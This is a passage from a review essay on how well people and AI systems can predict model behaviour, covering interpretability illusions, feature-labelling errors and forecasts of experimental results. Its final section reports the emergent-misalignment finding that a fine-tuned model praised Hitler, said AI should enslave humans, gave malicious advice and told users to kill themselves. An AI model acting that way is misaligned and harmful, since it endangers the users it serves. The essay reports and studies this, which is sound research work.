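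The people in this study were also trying to name the bird rather than predict the model. Tomczyk and colleagues did count how often a person's choice matched the model's (51.5% for the new classifier), but they split the confidence ratings by whether the person had found the true species. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) adapts Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test to language models and avoids this problem by telling people to predict the "robot's" answer instead of giving their own. The difference between the two tasks matters most when the model is wrong, because someone who knows a lot about birds will then tend to mispredict it.

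In a second task, the same 33 people saw one explanation, without the model's answer, and rated how confident they were that the model was right. Tomczyk and colleagues measured how well these ratings separated the model's correct answers from its mistakes, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Grad-CAM, which only shades the influential areas of the photograph, reached 0.65, and the new classifier reached 0.57. So people's confidence was only slightly informative with the new classifier's explanations in this task, although it had been most informative with them in the first.

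### Confident about what the explanation left out

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found a more serious limit to confidence in single answers. They showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for models that predict disease risk. For each explanation, participants judged two related statements as true, false or impossible to infer, and rated their confidence in each judgement. The explanation contained the answer to only one of the statements, so the correct response to the other was "impossible to infer".

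One explanation, for example, was a chart of how much the model relied on each biomarker overall. It showed which biomarker mattered most, but not whether a given biomarker had raised or lowered this particular patient's risk, though many people thought they could tell that from the chart too. People judged each statement by choosing one of three responses. Between 50% and 85% chose correctly when the explanation contained the answer, depending on the kind of explanation, compared with at most 39% when it did not.

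For the first kind of statement, all four kinds of explanation gave the same result: people who were right were significantly more confident than people who were wrong. For the second kind, people who invented an answer were more confident than people who saw that there was none, though this difference was significant only for the biomarker chart and a display of the whole model.

Part of this reversal may come from the wording of the responses. Someone may choose "cannot infer" because they have no idea, and will then count as both correct and unsure. Xuan and colleagues checked whether the least confident quarter of participants had chosen this response unusually often and found only a small difference (1.95 times in eight questions, compared with 1.88 for everyone). This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because someone who is generally confident may still pick "cannot infer"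 on a question that puzzles them.

The mistake closely resembles that of the researcher who inferred a rule about violent words from one highlighted "punch", or an eyewitness who picks someone from a lineup that doesn't include the culprit. Xuan and colleagues found that people most often read too much into the explanations they understood best. People who did well on the first kind of statement, which tested whether they understood what the explanation said, did no better on the second, which tested whether they read too much into it.

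### Is confidence in single answers a better guide than a global rating?

Eyewitness research suggests that confidence tracks accuracy more closely across one person's answers than across different people. There is also a statistical reason to expect this. People use rating scales differently, so one person's five out of seven may be another's three, which weakens any correlation across people. Comparing the same person's confidence in many answers largely avoids this problem.

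Some support for a link between confidence and accuracy comes from studies in which people answer questions with an AI's help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people were more accurate when they reported higher confidence. This relationship was stronger for questions about census records than for those about students, and it did not differ substantially between kinds of explanation. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people reported their confidence in themselves and in the AI before each task. Those with more confidence in themselves gave slightly more complete answers, but confidence in the AI was unrelated to how well people did.

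This last contrast may help explain Hase and Bansal's result. A student who rates an explanation highly is judging the tool, and her rating may well be a weaker guide to how accurately she predicts the model than her confidence in her own prediction. But people in these two studies were judging their own answers to a question, and they may know much more about those than about what a model will do.

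The evidence doesn't yet show that confidence in single answers is generally a better guide to predictive skill than a global rating of understanding. The global ratings that Baer and colleagues collected were somewhat useful when the explanation was correct, but of little use when it was not. The confidence that Xuan and colleagues recorded was useful when the explanation contained the answer and could be misleading when it did not. In both cases, the quality of the explanation and its relevance to the question seem to have mattered at least as much as the kind of rating. The tasks also differed too much to separate these influences by comparing the published numbers. Separating them would take an experiment in which the same people predict the same model, state a probability with each prediction, and rate their overall understanding before they learn the results.

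### People who work with models for a living

Most participants in these studies knew little about machine learning. Xuan and colleagues report that 79% of theirs had little or no knowledge of it, and about two-thirds of Baer and colleagues' participants had no technical background. Most spent between ten minutes and an hour and a half on the task. Professionals might do better.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this hope in *Interpreting Interpretability* in 2020. They gave 11 data scientists a dataset, a model trained on it, an interpretability tool and a tutorial. The tool was either SHAP or a package that displays a simpler kind of model directly. The researchers had planted faults in the data, modeled on problems that data scientists had told them they met at work. For one fault, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the model's predictions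 jump at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed this. Three noticed that the data contained education twice in different forms, which made each version look less important than it was, and one noticed that one type of employer appeared under three names.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Many leaned towards deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious about it. Some did so even when Kaur and colleagues had replaced the explanations with nonsense, although this was less common among the more experienced. The study is good evidence that professionals trust these tools too readily, but it did not compare how well they predicted the model with how well they felt they understood it, so it can't show how closely the two are related.

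A later experiment comes closer to answering this question. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 machine-learning practitioners about a dataset and a model, and gave only some of them interpretability tools. The questions included what change to a case would reverse the model's prediction, which is close to a counterfactual test. Kaur and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The model predicts that a 37-year-old passenger survived. Changing the passenger's age to 70 would not reverse the prediction, even though older passengers were less likely to survive, because the passenger was travelling first class.

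Practitioners who had charts from the tools spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without them, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Kaur and colleagues think the charts led people to settle for the first plausible answer. Interactive charts did not help, although the researchers had expected them to encourage more careful thought, and neither did previous experience with machine learning. Further analysis suggested that people tended to answer more accurately when they were less confident and more sceptical.

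*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), a smaller study, found something similar for SHAP, where people who were confident also answered the questions correctly. It found the opposite for LIME, where confident people with a lot of expertise often answered quickly and scored lower than those who took longer.

These results suggest that an outsider shouldn't treat a practitioner's confidence as a sign of accuracy without knowing how the practitioner became confident, and experience doesn't seem to remove this problem. They don't show that a confident practitioner is probably mistaken. The link between low confidence and accuracy in the 2024 experiment came from an exploratory analysis. It could arise if the tools made people both more confident and less accurate, even if confidence was a reasonable guide to accuracy among people using the same tool.

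No published study appears to have asked interpretability researchers how well they understand a model, or how sure they are of each prediction, and then scored their predictions. The practitioners in the 2024 experiment included some machine-learning researchers, but they answered questions about tables of data in a single session. A researcher who works on one language model for a year can test her ideas on it thousands of times, which might teach her when to trust her judgement. She also becomes very familiar with her own diagrams, which might make her overconfident. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

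## Why can a convincing account of a model's internals fail on new inputs?

A researcher who studies one language model for a year will see her account of it confirmed many times, but mostly on inputs like the ones she started with. An *out-of-distribution input* is a harder test because inputs of its kind are missing from the model's training data or from the data she used to develop her account. An account can fit every familiar case and still be wrong about these inputs, which are the ones where people most want to know in advance what the model will do.

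### Accounts that fit only familiar inputs

Researchers often simplify a model before they interpret it, as Anthropic does when it draws circuit diagrams of a replacement model. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether simplified versions keep behaving like the originals. The researchers trained small *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models, on strings containing 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. Each model had to predict which kind of closing bracket came next, which required finding the most recent bracket still open.

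A transformer does this kind of search with *attention*, which sets how much the model draws on each earlier position in the string. Friedman and colleagues simplified the numbers that determine attention by keeping only the few dimensions along which they varied most across 1,000 training strings. With four dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original still answered almost perfectly, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from it.

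The simplified version seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket sits at an odd or even depth. That may be enough for easy strings. On harder ones, the original model relies on finer distinctions, which the simplification omits because they vary less across the training strings. A researcher who understood the simplified version perfectly would still mispredict the original wherever the two disagree.

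She couldn't correct for this by assuming that the original model always does better than a simplified one. Friedman and colleagues also tried forcing all the attention onto the highest-scoring position. This version matched the original on every test except strings nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. She would have underestimated or overestimated the model depending on which simplification she had studied.

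Models that complete computer code showed the same pattern, though less uniformly. Friedman and colleagues trained them on Java, and the simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but not on more deeply nested Java. The results were worst for predictions that repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one *attention head*, one of the units that compute attention, cut agreement on these predictions to 75% in Java and 61% in the unfamiliar languages. All these models were small, and each test simplified one component at a time, so the gap for a whole circuit in a large model could be quite different.

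Neuroscientists have had this problem with living cells. Friedman and colleagues describe how early retina research used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Some retinal neurons respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, so no amount of testing with bars and grids would have revealed what they do.

### Several accounts that fit equally well

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. The Spanish noun needs a gender, and the model uses the masculine "el doctor". A researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine word and wants to know whether the model is biased, meaning that it used "el" because the person is a doctor.

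Suppose that in the training data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active for all of them could mean "doctor" or "male". The two interpretations lead to different predictions only for female doctors and men who are not doctors, and neither group appears in the data.

| Person in the sentence | In the training data? | If the neuron means "doctor" | If the neuron means "male" |
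|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | Yes | Active | Active |
| Female nurse | Yes | Inactive | Inactive |
| Female doctor | No | Active | Inactive |
| Male nurse | No | Inactive | Active |

On the first reading, the model is inferring gender from a profession, the bias the researcher was worried about. On the second, it is only representing gender. Sentences about male doctors fit both readings, so a million more of them would make her surer of whichever she had thought of first without favouring either. One sentence about a male nurse would be more useful than all of them, because the two readings imply different results for it.

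Even for a trivial task, an enormous number of accounts can fit the same model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to do this, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The researchers asked which method the network used and which parts of the network carried it out.

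The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so Méloux and colleagues could test every possible circuit. For each circuit, they removed the rest of the network and checked whether what remained still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. For each of these, they found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret its neurons as logical steps consistent with their activity. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of the same network, most of them incompatible with one another.

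Interpretability researchers also work in the other direction, by proposing a method and looking for it inside the network. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate methods by changing the network's internal activity and checking whether the output changed as each method implied. Both passed perfectly, in 159 different placements. Two researchers who had each proposed and tested a different one of these methods would therefore both have had good reason to feel they had found the answer.

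The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large language model, so it is unknown whether these models also have many valid circuit explanations.

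Having many explanations that fit does not always hurt prediction. XOR has only four possible inputs, and all 45,000 explanations give the right output for each. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a model might not care which explanation is true, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same results. Multiple explanations become a problem for prediction when they agree on everything tested but disagree about something untested, as they do for the male nurse.

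### Names taken from the examples that suggested them

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features for each layer of a model, too many for people to name by hand. Researchers therefore give a language model text samples that activate a feature, often those that activate it most strongly, and ask for a short description of the feature. They can then score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other samples.

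Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined features named in this way in Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta. One feature, named "references to coffee", was active on the word fragment "coff", and therefore also on "coffin". The feature did affect the model's output, but not in the way its name implied. When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin".

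This could happen because "coff" nearly always begins "coffee" in ordinary text. A handful of samples would suggest coffee, and most further samples would fit. But those further samples do little to test the name, because it came from samples like them. Counting them as new evidence is like counting the victim's recognition of Michael McAlister as new evidence when a sketch from her memory had led the police to him.

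Other names failed in different ways. A feature supposedly about Morocco was active on "morsel" and "morals". One described as "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also responded to the exposure setting on a camera. A feature for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison". Another, with a description about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all word fragments. Three features in different layers shared the name "references to coffee" but behaved differently.

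Some names held up. Another coffee feature responded to "espresso", worked in German and Japanese, and became more active the more closely a sentence related to coffee. Amplifying it made the model give coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink. Features for sadness, lists and phrases like "would have" also behaved roughly as described. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so the share of wrong names can't be estimated from their study. But the examples show that a researcher can't tell whether a name is accurate just by reading it.

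In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence that a feature's name is correct. They call the evidence weak if it is only selected examples that activate the feature, and moderate if the name also predicts the feature's activity on unseen examples, both positive and negative. Stronger evidence requires testing near misses, for which a wrong name would give wrong predictions. For a feature named "coffee", the word "coffin" is a near miss, but a sentence about quantum physics is not.

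Even a label for a feature that works in one kind of text may fail in another. Lee and colleagues describe a refusal feature that researchers had identified from chat conversations, but which failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Refusals may be hard to predict from such a feature, because the requests that matter most may not resemble either chat conversations or web text.

### Tools that produce pleasing output for anything

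If an interpretability tool would have produced an equally appealing explanation of a model that had learned nothing, the explanation's appeal is not evidence that it is correct. A lineup made up entirely of suspects has a similar defect, because even a witness who is guessing will pick a suspect.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested tools that highlight the parts of a picture that mattered to an image classifier. To see whether the resulting maps depended on what the classifier had learned, they replaced its learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, until none were left. The maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. They looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the classifier. Two other tools, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test because their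 maps changed with the model.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a zero might be labelled a seven. A model can memorise such labels but can't learn anything general from them. Guided Backprop's map for a model trained this way still marked most of the handwritten digit as relevant. A person would find this map convincing because she would look at the digit too.

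Visual inspection was unreliable even for tools whose output had changed. The outline of a bird stayed visible in maps from a tool called integrated gradients after several rounds of randomisation. But the correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero when Adebayo and colleagues took account of whether each point counted for or against the classification.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the verdict on particular tools. It used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, producing maps that picked out the right object and looked different from those of a random model. The original result therefore depends partly on the pictures. If a picture contains one object, a good map and a useless one may both outline it. This is a reason to be cautious about both condemning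 a tool and trusting an attractive map based on such a picture.

The problem is subtler with sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied them to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies of those models with randomized parameters. A language model described each feature, then used its description to judge whether marked words in new passages activated the feature. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. Scores fell to about chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced every word of the input with fresh random noise.

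A random network can have describable features because text has structure, and some of that structure survives random layers. For example, a feature can be active whenever "coffee" appears if some trace of the word remains in the network's activity. A description of that feature would be accurate and would pass a test on unseen text, but it would reveal nothing about what the model had learned. It also would not help predict what the model writes, since a random model writes nonsense.

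Heap and colleagues did find differences between trained and random models. The scores were further apart in the smallest models. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract ideas, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few words. Features from trained models may therefore still be meaningful, but a high average score is not enough to establish that the model learned them.

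### Predicting which rule a model has learned

Looking inside a model may still help to predict it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) set up a case much like that of the doctor and the male neuron, but with 270 real models and a way to check the answer.

Each model read a string of round brackets and classified it as true or false. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols, and c(j) the number of closing ones. For a string of n symbols, two rules are possible:

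counting rule: true if o(n) = c(n)

nesting rule: true if o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

The counting rule requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could learn either rule and be right on all of them. Li and colleagues then tested the models on 1,000 strings that satisfied the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

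| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | True | True | Training |
|)) | False | False | Training |
|)( | True | False | Test of which rule the model follows |

The models had one to three layers and differed in their training settings and random starting points. All classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but their answers on new ones varied widely. About a quarter followed the counting rule without exception, while others came close to the nesting rule. Some of the one-layer models followed neither and labeled a string true if it began with an opening bracket. These models must have suppressed this shortcut on familiar strings, where it would have mislabeled half of the false examples.

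To predict a model's rule, Li and colleagues looked at its attention at the end of each familiar string. They called a position a violation if more brackets had closed than opened by that point. In "())(" the only violation is the third symbol. An attention head tracks violations in a string if some attention threshold separates all the violations from all the other positions. They counted a head as hierarchical if it did this in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. They reasoned that tracking violations is of little use to a model unless it is following the nesting rule.

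That guess was usually right. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on most of the new strings. But 32% of the models that followed the rule had no hierarchical head, so looking for one would have missed them.

Li and colleagues then compared the heads with other ways of predicting the rule. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

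| Basis for the prediction | Models with familiar training settings | Models with unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who knew only how many layers and heads a model had, and how strongly its training had penalised large numbers, would have predicted best on familiar settings without looking inside. On unfamiliar settings she would have been guessing, while the heads still gave useful information. This is fairly good evidence that internal activity can help with prediction when past experience does not. But the five general statistics, which make no reference to violations, did just as well as the heads, so the interpretation apparently gave people a reason they could follow without making their predictions more accurate.

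Li and colleagues next tested whether the heads caused the behaviour they predicted. They *ablated* the attention by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols. In models with hierarchical heads that always favoured violations on the new strings, ablation made the model follow the nesting rule less, as expected if the heads help to carry it out.

The more common type, the sign-matching head, favours violations only if the last symbol is a violation. Every new string ends with equal totals, so its last symbol is not a violation, and these heads normally favoured the other positions. When Li and colleagues ablated attention in models with such heads, the models followed the nesting rule more. The presence of these heads was therefore good evidence that a model followed the rule, even though the heads made it follow the rule less. Ablating one head at a time,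 or replacing its attention with its average pattern, gave the same result. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

A second experiment used 79 models that turn English statements into questions. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a model that had learned to move the first auxiliary verb would begin with "Doesn't". A head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary again predicted the correct rule, with a score of 0.76, but ablating it changed almost nothing. So a pattern that predicts a behaviour can help it, hinder it or have no effect on it, and we can't tell which from the prediction alone.

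A simple classifier made these predictions about a model's general rule, so they don't tell us how confident a person would or should have been. Li and colleagues also had hundreds of similar models from which to learn which patterns go with which rules. A researcher studying one large language model doesn't, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may be harder to apply there.

### Should an explanation have to identify a cause?

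People who want different things from an explanation can disagree about the sign-matching heads. Many interpretability researchers test an account by intervention: if a component produces a behaviour, changing the component should change the behaviour. By that standard, the claim that these heads make the model follow the nesting rule is false. Li and colleagues think it is better to test whether an account predicts what the model does with unseen inputs, and the heads do predict this. They compare their approach to genetics, where researchers can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without first tracing the mechanism. Similarly, some people in Baer and colleagues' study predicted the AI well but described its rule wrongly.

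Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the strongest case for causes. They use a ladder of three kinds of question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and apply it to refusal:

- **Association:** does some internal activity go along with refusing? If so, one can read refusal off the activity, but the model may not use it to refuse.
- **Intervention:** does changing the activity change how often the model refuses? If so, it gives some control over the tested prompts, but it may not be the only mechanism or work on new attempts to get round the refusal.
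- **Counterfactual:** for one particular prompt that got past the model's safeguards, what change would have made it refuse? Answering this takes further assumptions about how the parts of the model depend on each other.

Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on the next. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method showed. For example, a paper might say that a layer "encodes" something when the experiment found only a correlation. They attribute this mainly to unsettled vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings are wrong.

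Their answer to people who care only about what works is that success on one set of inputs may not carry over to others. Edits to a model's knowledge can stop working when someone rephrases the question, and detectors trained on internal activity can fail when the kind of text changes. A correlation holds as long as whatever produced it stays the same, so researchers who know what produced it can predict which change would break it. In Li and colleagues' own results, the training settings were the best predictor when the settings were familiar but useless when they were new.

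This is a good argument, but it supports knowing the cause more than it supports any particular intervention. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers changed a model's answer by editing its activity, but the edit worked through a route the model did not normally use, so its success pointed to the wrong mechanism. An intervention's effect on familiar inputs may also not carry over to new ones. In the bracket models, ablating the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but substantially changed behaviour on new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention hardly mattered.

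The two standards therefore overlap. Joshi and colleagues want causal evidence largely because they want findings to hold in new situations, which Li and colleagues propose to test directly. Li and colleagues also cite work in which features that cause a model's behaviour predicted its errors on unfamiliar inputs better than features that only correlate with it. The choice of standard matters most for someone who wants to change a model. Someone forecasting whether a bracket model will nest only needs to know that sign-matching heads correlate with nesting, but an engineer who strengthened those heads to encourage nesting would probably get less of it.

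Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism in repeated runs and after small changes to the input. It is predictive if it identifies inputs that will cause trouble before anyone has seen the trouble.

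A finding can meet part of this standard and miss the rest. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that operates websites and tried to use a button or search box that wasn't there in 32.6% of 2,071 actions. They could predict these mistakes from the model's internal activity before it had written anything, with a score of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing. Pushing the activity away from the pattern associated with mistakes corrected 85% of them and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. The finding appeared to meet both the predictive and the causal standard, but the correction lost much of its effect after a minor change to how the prompt listed the available actions.

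## Can AI researchers forecast experimental results, and do they know when they can?

Researchers can't run every experiment they think of, so they have to guess which ones will work. These forecasts are usually about how well a method will score, whereas forward simulation is about how a model will answer one request. But they test people who study AI for a living, and they can be checked by running the experiment.

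### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked language-model researchers which of two ideas from recent conference papers had worked better. For example, a pair might be two ways to trick a model into answering harmful requests. An idea counted as better if it had scored higher on most of the tests in the original paper.

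Five researchers judged the pairs on each of five topics, including reasoning and alignment. They had written an average of 19 papers each, about two-thirds had published on the topic they were judging, and they spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority picked the winner in 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), which is about chance.

The researchers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. They sided with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people answered by tossing coins.

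Wen and colleagues also counted only the best researcher on each topic, whom they identified from scores on these same 45 pairs. This raised accuracy to 60.0%. If five people guess independently on nine pairs, the best of them will get about 69% right on average, so the 60% is no evidence of skill. Only a test on new pairs could show whether those five researchers are better than their colleagues.

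An AI system did better than the researchers, getting 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%). Wen and colleagues built it by training GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and letting it search older papers. Its lead of seven pairs could be partly luck, but it also got 77% right on 1,585 pairs from several areas of AI research, so it clearly had some skill. GPT-4.1 without the extra training did about as well as guessing.

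The researchers were often wrong when the more mathematically complex idea was the worse one. This fits Ylikoski's suspicion that people confuse mastering a difficult theory with understanding what it describes, although people might favor an impressive idea for other reasons.

The test was hard because every pair of ideas came from a published paper, so few were ideas that any expert would reject. More importantly, the researchers gave a choice and a reason but no confidence rating, so we can't tell whether they knew they were guessing or were confident and wrong half the time.

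### How well do AI models forecast experiments?

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models to predict a number instead of making a choice. Each model saw a working program for a task such as estimating taxi fares, the program's score, and a proposed change with the exact code edits, then predicted the new score. Other runs of AI models had proposed and made the changes, half intended to improve the score and half to worsen it, which gave 269 real outcomes to compare with the predictions.

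The table measures changes in units of the typical spread of outcomes on the same task. R² is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the outcomes and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Model | R² | Predicted the right direction | Average prediction when the real change was 1 | Average real change when the prediction was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
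| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the fourth column that every model underestimates how much an idea will change the score. But the comparison in this column starts from the actual result and works back to the prediction. Someone predicting rolls of a fair die can do no better than to guess 3.5 every time. She will underestimate every six, even though her predictions are right on average.

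Calibration, as eyewitness researchers use the word, starts from the statement and looks at what happened. The last column does this. It follows from the published figures, assuming that a straight line fits and passes close to zero:

average real change per unit predicted = R² / (average prediction per unit of real change)

For Opus 5.5 this is 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.80. When it predicted a change, the real change was on average about a fifth smaller than predicted. By this measure all five models overstated the effects they predicted. This ratio is the more useful figure for someone deciding whether to run an experiment, because she has only the prediction to go on.

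Bansal and colleagues did not ask the models for confidence, so neither figure measures whether a model can distinguish its good predictions from its bad ones. Knowing this would be valuable because accuracy varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another. The models also predicted direction more accurately when the real change was large, but nobody knows how large a change will be until the experiment is over.

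The study included no human forecasters, so it can't show whether current models forecast better than researchers. The models also saw the exact code, while the researchers in the earlier study saw only summaries of the ideas.

### A result that few people expected

Some experiments produce results that hardly anyone had thought to predict. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of supplying insecure code without warning the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by asserting that AI should enslave humans and giving malicious advice. This did not happen when the training examples included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a computer security class.

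The team found this by accident. They had trained the model for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own behaviour, according to *On Emergent Misalignment*, a blog post that collects reactions to the paper. When they asked the model whether it was aligned with human values, it gave itself a low score, so they checked whether it was.

Before publishing, Owain Evans and his colleagues surveyed researchers who did not know the results, in what Evans later described to 80,000 Hours as "a little survey". Each respondent read a long list of possible experimental results, which mixed the real ones with plausible alternatives, and judged how surprising each would be. Evans reported that the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

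After the paper came out, several people online said the result was obvious. The survey is better evidence than their recollections, because people who know how something turned out have trouble working out what they would have expected. Jennifer Thompson similarly misremembered how sure she had been when she first picked out Ronald Cotton's photograph.

A survey question can give away the result even when people are asked in advance. If the team had asked only whether it would be surprising if insecure code made a model praise Hitler, respondents could have guessed that it had, since there would be little other reason to ask. Listing alternatives hides the real result, as long as they are plausible enough that it doesn't stand out. The alternatives also provide a comparison. If a respondent finds everything on the list surprising, their answers don't show that the real result was especially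 surprising.

People can also be vague about what they predicted. The commentator Colin Fraser wrote, "I did predict it and I'm still surprised." He had expected that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. The blog post gives this only modest credit, which seems right because the prediction would have fitted almost any odd behaviour.

One of the journal's referees first described the work as a study of "an unexpected generalisation effect", but argued in the second round of review that the result was not surprising. The referee's reason, given in the *Peer Review File* published with a later version of the paper, was that researchers had already found a single direction in models' internal activity that controls refusal, and narrow training could disturb it. Betley and colleagues replied that refusal concerns harmful requests, whereas their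 model gave harmful answers to harmless ones. They had also tested a model trained to stop refusing, and it behaved quite differently.

Even if the referee was right about the mechanism, explaining a result afterwards is much easier than predicting it. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted this kind of generalisation. An account of a model's internals can make a result feel inevitable even when nobody used that account to predict it.

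### Why a surprise rating is not a forecast

The survey shows that respondents did not expect the result, but not whether their expectations were well calibrated. "Highly surprising" could mean a 1% chance to one person and a 15% chance to another. If a researcher gives a 5% chance to each of twenty unrelated results, she should expect one of them to happen on average, so one such result doesn't show that she was poorly calibrated.

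Surprise also depends on more than probability. Any particular set of winning lottery numbers is extremely improbable, but nobody is surprised when it comes up. A model that praises Hitler is shocking as well as improbable, and respondents may have rated it as surprising partly because it is shocking.

The results on the list were not independent, either. One mistaken belief could have caused the surprise at the malicious advice, the hostility to humans and the Hitler mentions, as with the boxing researcher's ten wrong predictions. The team also ran the survey for a finding that had already surprised them. This is a good way to confirm that a result is surprising, but it can't show how often results surprise researchers in general.

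A proper forecast would also have needed a question with a definite answer, and later disputes about the size of the effect suggest that such a question would have been hard to write. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that the misalignment rate was 20% on the main questions but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, and suggests that the choice of the main questions may have inflated the rate. A forecast that "more than 10% of answers will be misaligned" would have been right on the main questions but wrong on the other 48. The referee who was not surprised also noted that the rate on the 48 questions was about 3% or less for models other than GPT-4o.

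Betley and colleagues replied that the exact size of the effect matters little, because it varies with the model and the question. They argued that a model that tells users to kill themselves even a few per cent of the time is a serious problem, and cited later work with rates of up to 40%. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports produced the effect more often than insecure code did.

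Other studies question what the rates mean. Joshi and colleagues trained models on harmless material, such as aesthetic preferences, and still classified 4.5% to 5.9% of the coherent answers as misaligned. An earlier study had found about 4% after training on deliberately bad code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to minor properties of the training data. For instance, good examples had seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the rate also depends on which model judges the answers and where researchers set the cut-offs.

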